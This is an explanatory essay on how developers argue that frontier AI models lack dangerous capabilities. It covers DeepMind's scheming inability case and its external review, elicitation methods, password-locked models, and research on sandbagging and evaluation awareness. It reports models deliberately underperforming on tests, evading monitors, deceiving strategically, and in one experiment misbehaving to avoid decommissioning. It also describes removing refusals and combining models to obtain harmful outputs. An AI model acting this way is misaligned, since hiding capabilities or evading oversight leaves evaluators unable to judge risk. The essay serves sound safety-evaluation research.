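| Threat | The model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | An attack that nobody listed |
| Risk model | It cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at attacking infrastructure | Another attack that the model finds easier |
| Proxy task | It cannot reach an apprentice's score on the exercises | Real attacks that need different skills |
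| Test setting | It cannot reach that score as an agent with hints | Attackers who use the model in another way |
| Result | It scored below the apprentices | Poor elicitation, scoring errors or sandbagging |

To keep the work manageable, developers test only the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated skills. If a model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. This reasoning assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people. A model might write code that would take an expert days and then get stuck on a login page, so an attack that experts rank as difficult could be the first one it makes possible. The experts may also not know which attacks are easiest, since governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking national cybersecurity agencies.

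The institute asked developers to try the template on real systems, but current practice is less explicit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a written safety case for a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A model that has reached none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities that the threats require. DeepMind therefore has to argue in full that its safeguards work, but it can leave the inability argument as a set of test results and a verdict.

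### Clearing a model that lacks a prerequisite

DeepMind did publish a full inability case for another threat, scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Evaluators cannot set a capture-the-flag exercise for every way a model might plot against its developer, so they ask which skills any such plot would need.

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. They considered sabotage of code, of research and of the company's decisions, and argued that a model would need two skills for any of these. One was basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The other was stealth, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled humans could.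 They tested the model with eleven awareness challenges and five stealth challenges, and concluded that it lacked the skills.

They set such a high threshold for stealth because they compared the model with an employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those few to succeed.

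If the harm needs both skills, the developer only has to show that one is missing, which makes the argument much stronger. Suppose the tests leave a 20 per cent chance that the model has each skill, and that the two chances are independent. The chance that it has both is then 4 per cent. If either skill alone is enough to cause the harm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 36 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the claim about what the harm requires, because the test results are the same in both cases.

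That claim depends on which version of the threat the assessors imagine. A slow campaign to change a company's culture might well need all the skills that Dassanayake and colleagues list as prerequisites for manipulation, but blackmail could need far fewer of them if the model has come across compromising information about someone.

DeepMind ran the challenges again on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, which the company judged too few to reach its misalignment level. The company treated this part of its assessment as exploratory at the time. The September 2025 edition of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the misalignment levels as "intended for illustration only" and included no explicit risk-acceptance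 rule for them.

The result still affected how DeepMind interpreted other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reply is reasonable if the model does lack those capabilities, but if the evaluation missed them, DeepMind has used a false result to discount a warning.

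The margin may be narrowing. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that DeepMind reported unspecified gains on the misalignment tests for the following model but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the level. In April 2026, the company made stealth and situational awareness a regular part of its framework. Once a model reaches the new level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including the risk from using the model internally.

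### The external review

Later that month Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published a review of the 2025 case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers had each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, then tried to refute it. They concluded that DeepMind was not justified in claiming that its test results could show that the two skills were absent.

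The first question was whether severe harm requires stealth, and two software failures suggest it does not. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything.

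The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence against the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, and companies make so many changes that a few harmful ones will get through by chance. A model trying to cause a particular disaster might need more skill, but it could try many times and might not try to avoid being found out afterwards.

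The reviewers also checked the papers DeepMind had cited as evidence that situational awareness is necessary. One of those papers describes ways training can go wrong without situational awareness. The reviewers thought the literature supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's conclusion. In one, the model has to do something forbidden and remove the traces, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. A third test is a long task that a model could fail through bad planning, so failure is weak evidence about stealth. The remaining two counted weakly against DeepMind's conclusion. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, although the reviewers thought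 this measured persuasion more than stealth.

Barrett and colleagues found the eleven awareness tests even less varied. Nine tested whether a model would notice that its own settings stopped it from finishing a task, and change them. The researchers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Suppose an aware model would fail each distinct test half the time, for unrelated reasons. It would fail all eleven tests once in 2,048 attempts if they were distinct, but would fail all three once in eight. Counting the nine similar tests as separate evidence would therefore make someone far too confident that a model is unaware.

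Their most basic objection was that the case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". A model with even modest awareness of its situation could recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. Its failures are evidence that it lacks awareness only if it was trying to pass, and DeepMind gave no separate reason to think it was. The objection is strong against the awareness tests alone, but it would be much weaker if evaluators had other evidence that the model was trying.

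The reviewers use the word "circular" for a different problem. If AI systems help write the monitors, logs and tests that people will later use to oversee AI systems, a misaligned model could weaken the human oversight that the safety case relies on.

They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked robust stealth on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacked the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about awareness.

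DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review contains no reply from the company. Phuong and colleagues had already raised many of the objections themselves, warning that the stealth tests might be too hard or too specific, that their human comparison groups were small and noisy, and that sandbagging or better scaffolds could undermine the results. They still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers argued that a developer cannot base a deployment decision on a case with known gaps unless it estimates the remaining risk and explains why that risk is acceptable.

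How much this counts against DeepMind depends on what the case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether it had supported a decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research. They held it to the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system that could do great damage. Exploratory research would deserve a milder judgment, but the stricter standard is fair because DeepMind went on to use the same tests for Gemini 3 Pro.

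### Getting the missing skill from outside

Even a correct finding that a model lacks a skill may be weak evidence about the system that people use. Barrett and colleagues drew a diagram of a typical deployment with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the software that assembles its instructions and the people who approve its actions. They argued that DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these components.

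The other components can supply much of what the model lacks. A model that would never work out where it is running may find this in its instructions. It may also learn a little in each session and save notes to a memory that later sessions can read. A scaffold can divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless to a monitor, so the model itself needs less stealth. In the earlier illustration, the chance of danger rises from 4 per cent to 20 per cent if the deployment supplies situational awareness, because only stealth is still in doubt.

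DeepMind had partly allowed for this by the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro. It gave the model 50 attempts at the challenges and a scaffold that prompted it to reason and reflect. This brings out more of what the model can do in the test, but it does not reproduce the memory, permissions and documents the model would have inside the company.

People can also make up for what a model lacks, often without meaning to. In one scenario from the review, a safety researcher sets up a test environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model finds passwords and uses them to establish itself on an outside computer. It needs skill at hacking and long-term planning, but stealth and situational awareness are helpful rather than necessary, because the researcher has already given it that access.

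A second model can be a helper too. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that would comply but lacked the skill. In one method, a person divided the job and sent the hard but harmless parts to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one. In the other, the weak model wrote harmless problems related to the real task, then used the strong model's solutions as examples to follow.

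The pairs produced insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative posts far more often than either model did alone. The strong model did not have to produce anything harmful. An evaluator who tested the models separately could correctly report that the strong one refused and the weak one was not good enough. The models are now long out of date, but the problem does not depend on them. A finding that a weak model cannot do the hard parts of a task is useful only as long as no other model or person does those parts for it.

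Developers now take other companies' models into account, though often for a different purpose. When Google DeepMind judges whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, because releasing its own would then add little risk. But a public model can also make a release more dangerous, even if the new model refuses every harmful request, because someone could combine the new model's skill with a less skilled public model that refuses nothing.

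Barrett and colleagues point out that a company running many copies of one model may give each copy only the access it needs for its job, while the copies together can reach almost everything on the network. If the copies can communicate, they might do things that no single copy could. The comparison with an employee then no longer holds, because companies design their oversight to catch individual people.

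Evaluators cannot try every way of dividing a task among models, tools and people, but they can list the steps of the threat and identify which ones an attacker can already do with other help. If only two steps remain difficult, the new model's ability at those two matters more than its score on the whole task. A model that can do both may make the attack possible even if it fails the whole task on its own.

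### When the proxy is wrong

Failing a proxy task shows that a model can't carry out a threat only if any system that could carry it out would pass. When a model passes, evaluators have good reason for alarm only if most systems that pass could carry out the threat. Few tasks meet both conditions, so evaluators need to know which conclusion a test can support.

Suppose the parents ask their son to fetch a toy instead of the pills. If the toy is on top of a wardrobe, he may fail even though he can reach the kitchen shelf. If it is on the coffee table, he will succeed, and they may buy a lock they don't need. If they ask him to reach the shelf by climbing a rope and he fails, they still won't know whether he could reach it by standing on a chair.

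DeepMind's awareness tests have two of these faults, if its reviewers are right. A model can fail them because it gives up too soon or uses tools badly, so they may be harder than the real task. Most of them also test only whether the model can discover its situation by examining its settings, which it doesn't need to do if it can read about its situation in its instructions.

A proxy that is easier than the real task, like the biology quiz, is safer for concluding that a capability is absent, because a model that fails the proxy will probably fail the real task too. To test whether models can speed up AI research, DeepMind gives them research tasks that take people several hours each. These tasks cover only a small part of what researchers do, so DeepMind argues that a model that does badly on them is unlikely to accelerate progress much. The argument could still fail if a model sped up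 research in some other way, such as by doing thousands of small chores.

Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity results show how much the choice of proxy can matter. Google DeepMind gave the model 12 hard challenges, each testing a single skill that attackers need, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. It solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the company's alert threshold. DeepMind then tried 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, each with several stages to finish in order. The model solved none of them from end to end, and DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

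DeepMind had commissioned the new, more realistic challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy for models. A model that can do each step separately may well lose track of what it is doing during a long attack, so the 11 successes don't prove that it could carry one out.

But DeepMind defines the critical level by how much a model helps people who launch high-impact attacks, and people can join the steps together themselves. A criminal who can plan an attack but cannot write the code for it might get everything he needs from a model that solves 11 of the 12 single-skill challenges. Completing the whole attack is therefore too hard a test of whether a model would help him. DeepMind itself says that automating these skills even partly would reduce the resources attackers need, which supports this worry. The company kept extra safeguards in place as a precaution, which limits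 the harm if its conclusion is wrong.

A developer that replaces its tests whenever a model passes them could keep concluding for a long time that a capability is absent. Replacing a test is justified when the new one is closer to the threat, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the reason. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on, and recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

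Evaluators can check a proxy by giving it to people whose abilities they already know. If professionals who can carry out the real attack often fail, the proxy is too hard, and failing it doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. A proxy that beginners often pass, even though they can't carry out the attack, will raise false alarms. Evaluators can also ask experts to predict from a model's scores how it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet, and then check the predictions.

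The most direct check for misuse is to give some people the model and others only the internet, and compare what they achieve. DeepMind considered early results from one such trial, in which novices did real laboratory work with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These trials are expensive, and volunteers may try less hard than a determined attacker. Goemans and colleagues say the shortage of reliable data from such trials makes an inability case less credible.

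## Drawing out the best performance before calling a model incapable

A well-chosen test can still mislead if the evaluators run it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test got from a model and the performance somebody could get from it. If the gap is wide, evaluators may certify that an ability is absent when they have failed to bring it out.

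The parents can make this mistake with their son. If they ask him to fetch "the analgesics", he will come back with nothing because he doesn't know the word, and they won't learn how high he can reach.

### How a capable model fails

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, so a model that slightly favours a wrong answer will give that answer every time. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 40 per cent and the right one 35 per cent, and the software instead picks in proportion to those probabilities, an evaluator who asks ten times has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

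In 2020, when people were collecting foolish answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 as proof of what it didn't know, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that sampling a model's answers can prove that it has some knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. A comment in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes critics who published errors of this kind. They set the temperature to zero and got the wrong answer every time, on questions where drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always have found the right one.

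Refusals can hide much more capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Human experts scored about 20 per cent. A copy that OpenAI's researchers trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the experts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

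Other failures come from the test setup. The evaluators may withhold a web browser that any attacker would have, or set a token limit that cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. The scaffold may parse the model's commands incorrectly. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, a little work on the scaffold raised the models' scores substantially, and after about ten days many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities.

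### The methods and their costs

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its main training and compares them by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same performance without the improvement. A gain of 5 means that the improvement helps as much as training with five times the compute.

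| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
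| Agent scaffold | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | about 10% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The gains also can't simply be multiplied, because two methods may fix the same weakness. The models are also old, and developers now train models to reason step by step, so prompting them to do so adds less than it once did.

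The costs matter as much as the gains, because many people who could never build a model like GPT-4 could afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million. Some fine-tuning methods cost less than 0.01 per cent of the original training, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000.

**Prompting** takes less effort than the other methods. An evaluator can tell the model to plan first, split the task into parts or check its work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By this definition, a model lacks a capability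 only if no reasonable prompt would bring it out, including prompts that nobody tried. Evaluators should suspect their prompts if rewording a question changes the score a lot. The Frontier Model Forum adds that very uneven results on similar tasks may point to a fault in the test.

**Solved examples** show the model what kind of answer the test expects, so it loses fewer marks by misunderstanding the task. They also push it towards the methods of whoever wrote them, which may suit people better than models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* reports that in one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. If many answers are correct but in the wrong format, the evaluators need better examples or a better grader.

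**Tools and scaffolds** matter most in long tasks, where a model has to act, look at the result and remember what it has tried. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5 to 71 per cent. Evaluators comparing several models should give them all the same scaffold, but a claim that a model cannot do something has to hold for the best scaffold an attacker could get.

An evaluator can check whether the current scaffold works by reading the transcripts, but can't test scaffolds that nobody has built. The checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends counting the spurious failures in the transcripts and fixing their causes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating these easily fixed failures from limits that a particular attacker might sometimes overcome, and both from basic limits of the model. If a report gives a low score without explaining why the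 model failed, readers can't tell which of these caused it.

**Repeated attempts** help when somebody can recognise a success. An attacker who wants to break into a program can run each attempt and see whether it works, so one good answer in ten is enough. Someone following instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to find out that a step was wrong. In that case, evaluators can have the model answer many times and take the most common answer, but this helps only if that answer is right. In the earlier example, the most common answer would be wrong, 40 to 35. Wallace and colleagues tried this method on a set of multiple-choice biology questions and found no improvement. Evaluators who count any success among several attempts should therefore say how an attacker would know which attempt had succeeded. If they allow only one attempt at a task that an attacker could retry freely, the score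 is too low.

**Removing refusals** shows what a user could get by defeating the model's safeguards. Developers usually do this by training a "helpful-only" copy that complies with every request. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe prompts until it refused almost none of them, with little loss on general science questions. A model that complies may still do badly. Redwood Research points out that it may retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate what a typical person would write instead of working out the best answer. Counting refusals won't detect either problem, but evaluators can look for answers that become vague at the decisive step and compare them with the model's answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty.

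**Fine-tuning on the task itself** is the strongest method in common use. Evaluators train the model further on examples of the skill, then test it on new ones. If the test problems resemble the training problems too closely, the model may pass from memory and seem more capable than it is. If it hardly improves even on the problems it trained on, the training has probably failed, and its low test score is weak evidence about what it could do.

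### Experiments with hidden abilities

Evaluators rarely know the size of the elicitation gap, because they don't know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the strong performance without the password. An earlier post from Redwood Research, *Password-locked models*, proposes building such models to test how well evaluations work on a model that isn't trying to perform well, and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

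In the coding experiment, a locked model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers used 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve. They ran similar experiments with 12,500 maths problems, 15,439 multiple-choice questions and 3,726 pieces of faulty code that the model had to criticise. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final testing, so that the model couldn't pass by remembering answers.

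Fine-tuning on good solutions worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred solutions, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Solutions in one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

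The solutions had to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it did better than Llama but often remained far below its own hidden level, no matter how many solutions they used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from that test.

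Evaluators who lack good solutions to train a model on can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful answers. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and criticism. It did much worse in maths, because the weak model that the locked one imitated hardly ever found a right answer, which left almost nothing to reward. When the locked model imitated random text, the method recovered nothing.

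This seriously limits testing of very capable models. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any human expert, nobody can write the solutions that make fine-tuning so effective, and evaluators have to fall back on the less reliable method. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to recover a strongly locked coding skill, but training on filtered solutions from a smaller model recovered it fully in about 100 steps. Solutions from a weaker model may therefore be good enough if somebody can filter them.

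Experiments like these let evaluators estimate s, the chance that a test brings out an ability the model has. The estimate is probably too high for abilities that nobody planted. A password is a simple trigger, and the researchers had just trained the model in the skill it unlocks. An ability that a model picked up by accident may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some very small models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards. Unlocking these models still worked, but it took two to four times as much data.

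Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, in which training disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden skill. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but that activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights, could not. They recommended fine-tuning.

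*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* overturns part of the earlier conclusion that steering fails. Its version of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered hidden coding skills in three others. Steering at carefully chosen places in the network beat steering at randomly chosen layers by 22 to 45 percentage points, and beat steering everywhere by up to 55. The earlier conclusion was itself a finding of absence, and it was wrong for password-locked models because nobody had yet used steering well enough.

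Another follow-up, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), looks for small components of the network that suppress the hidden skill. Changing them reveals the skill but has little effect on the accuracy of a model that is already doing its best. That comparison is a useful check for any strong method, because one that also greatly improves models with nothing to reveal may be teaching the skill.

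Teaching the model during an evaluation is a problem if the goal is to measure what it can already do. It matters less if attackers could teach the model too, as anyone who downloads its weights can try to do.

### Trying to find the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could give the model a lot of further training but could not build one like it from scratch.

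For biology, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to answer specialist questions with the help of a web browser. Early tests showed it was furthest behind human experts in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had another model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a browser and a set of security tools, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

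The biology scores rose substantially, but the model still fell short of experts at correcting procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3.

The cybersecurity scores hardly moved. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, it did not try to use it 74 per cent of the time, and it found something useful by browsing only 4 per cent of the time. It also failed on all five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did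 not reach High in either field.

The study is good evidence against the claim that a little extra training would have made gpt-oss very dangerous. The researchers used their company's best training methods and reported how much other methods added. For cybersecurity, they also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these additions improved performance by more than four percentage points.

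The cybersecurity result is less certain than the biology result because a better scaffold might have prevented some of the model's failures. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues attribute these failures to its limited general ability as an agent, which OpenAI had already trained extensively. But they used only basic scaffolds, and they acknowledge that other researchers have improved results with scaffolds that track progress and delegate work to subagents.

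In biology, the main gap was knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data, and the researchers did not put it back. Instead, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biological data. After similar training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology. This suggests that an attacker would not gain much quickly by restoring the filtered data, but the researchers did not test that directly.

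The study also relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. If o3 was more dangerous than the company believed, gpt-oss's lower scores are less reassuring. The claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download is better supported, because the researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training. They therefore probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

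### How much effort is enough

Evaluators only need to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in their threat model could. Without that limit, developers could reasonably object that there is always another prompt to try. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing. A teenager with a chat window will not fine-tune a model, but a government might do so for years, and it could also steal weights that a company meant to keep private.

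Redwood Research suggests comparing the labour and skills of the test team with those of the attackers. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who would use the model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. The contractors can't match everyone who experiments with a public model, but they can read the same published methods as the terrorists. New methods will appear later, which is a reason to retest after release. The comparison covers only what people could do with a model, so a developer who worries about the model acting on its own needs a separate argument that it did not deliberately underperform on the tests.

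A report should also state how much the most recent work raised the model's score. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent, the alarm threshold is 60, and the last doubling of effort added two points. If each further doubling adds half as much as the one before, all future work together will add only two more points. If each adds another two points, the model will reach the threshold after ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort so far. If the evaluation took one engineer a week, that is roughly 20 years of one person's work, which is too much for most criminals but easy for a state.

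OpenAI got a similar estimate from its tests of repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues extended the curve of the model's scores on professional-level hacking challenges and calculated that it would solve 75 per cent of them with 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. So the same test result can support a finding that the capability is absent for the second threat but not for the first.

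When a team's recent attempts to raise a model's score bring only small gains, this suggests that more work of the same kind would add little, but other methods might still add a lot. A team may spend a month rewording prompts to gain one point and then gain 30 from a new scaffold. The evaluation report should therefore give the gains for each kind of method separately and name any kinds the team did not try.

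Few developers publish enough to make this possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about elicitation for their leading models, both with each other and with the European Union's code of practice, which asks developers who sign it to match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, although OpenAI did not always specify which tests used which. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. They may have done the work without reporting it, but that leaves outsiders little basis for estimating s. Google DeepMind reported giving its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, so readers can consider whether an attacker would make more.

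## Checking whether a model is hiding what it can do

Better prompts, better tools and further training help evaluators when a capable model fails by accident. They are less certain to work against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Either the model or the company that built it may be responsible.

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. A developer might also train a model to look weak in order to release it without expensive safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could make a model look weak by mistake. Training meant to remove a dangerous skill might only hide it, and training meant to stop a model from refusing requests might leave it answering them badly.

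Either kind of sandbagging makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill. In the earlier example, failing a good test lowered the probability that the model has the skill from 50 per cent to about 9. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that a capable model would hold back, the test detects the skill in a capable model only 63 times in 100 instead of 90, and failing it lowers the probability only to 27 per cent. More tests hardly help, because a model that holds back on one will probably hold back on the others, so the probability stays above 23 per cent however many it fails.

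*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) considers whether a model could deliberately fail tests of its ability to hide its reasoning from a monitor. In these tests, evaluators give the model increasing help and finally train it to evade the monitor. Schulz argues that current models may already be able to fail deliberately at every stage before the training, and that they might undermine the training too.

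### What researchers have induced and what they have observed

Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated most models as low-risk for deception and scheming, and placed several reasoning models in a middle zone. The 2026 edition summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a broad multiple-choice test, then told them to hit a lower target. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. This is evidence that they can control their scores, but not that they would do so unasked.

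Some models underperform without being trained to deceive. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens when the prompt hints at what will happen after the evaluation. On programming tasks, however, the models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. The paper suggests this is because code has to run.

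In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a model that concealed a bad goal whenever it suspected it was being watched. They gave 13 open-weight reasoning models simple tests in which misbehaving would avert a threat, such as being decommissioned. The models recognised that they were being tested, but most either misbehaved anyway or declined to out of honesty. None showed signs of behaving well because it was being watched. This is only indirect evidence about hidden skills, and it does not cover the largest companies' closed models.

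None of these studies documents a released model hiding a dangerous skill in a real safety test. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed. Taylor and colleagues think today's models would probably leave detectable traces unless somebody had trained them not to, but they give no strong assurance of this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that hides a skill only during evaluations must recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure this by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one OpenAI training run. Haroen and colleagues note that such remarks can become more common while developers are training a model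 only to be more capable.

These counts leave out models that recognise a test but don't write that they have. They also depend heavily on the test. In October 2026, Haroen and colleagues reported that Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, identified a simple sales scenario as an evaluation in every run, but they had made the scenario easy to recognise.

They then tested how a model behaves when it believes that a harmless task is being used to measure dangerous capabilities. They told Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one version, each question came with a note saying that the task was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43 per cent of the questions with the note and on none without it.

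Doubt about the note seems to have kept the figure from being higher. The model's reasoning expressed doubt in about half the runs, and in nearly all of those it answered honestly. When its reasoning treated the note as true, it almost always underperformed. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that supported the note's claims, and the rate rose to 96 per cent. The model still never underperformed on questions without the note, so the training had not simply damaged its ability to analyse data.

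The experiment shows that a model can seem less prone to sandbagging than it is because it doesn't believe the evaluators' story. It does not show that Kimi K2.6 sandbags in normal use, because the researchers had told it to conceal its goal. The method is promising because evaluators can measure what the model does on the harmless task without the note, instead of guessing at a hidden skill. If the score doesn't fall when they add the note, they can't conclude that the model would never sandbag, because it may still disbelieve the note or have too little reason to underperform.

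### The auditing game

Evaluators usually don't know whether a model is hiding something, so they can't easily measure how well they detect it. In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, reported on a contest in which the organisers did know. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models.

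A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password. An ordinary model could score no more than five points below the model it was built from, but the red team could give it odd behaviours to make it look suspicious. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges, and noughts and crosses.

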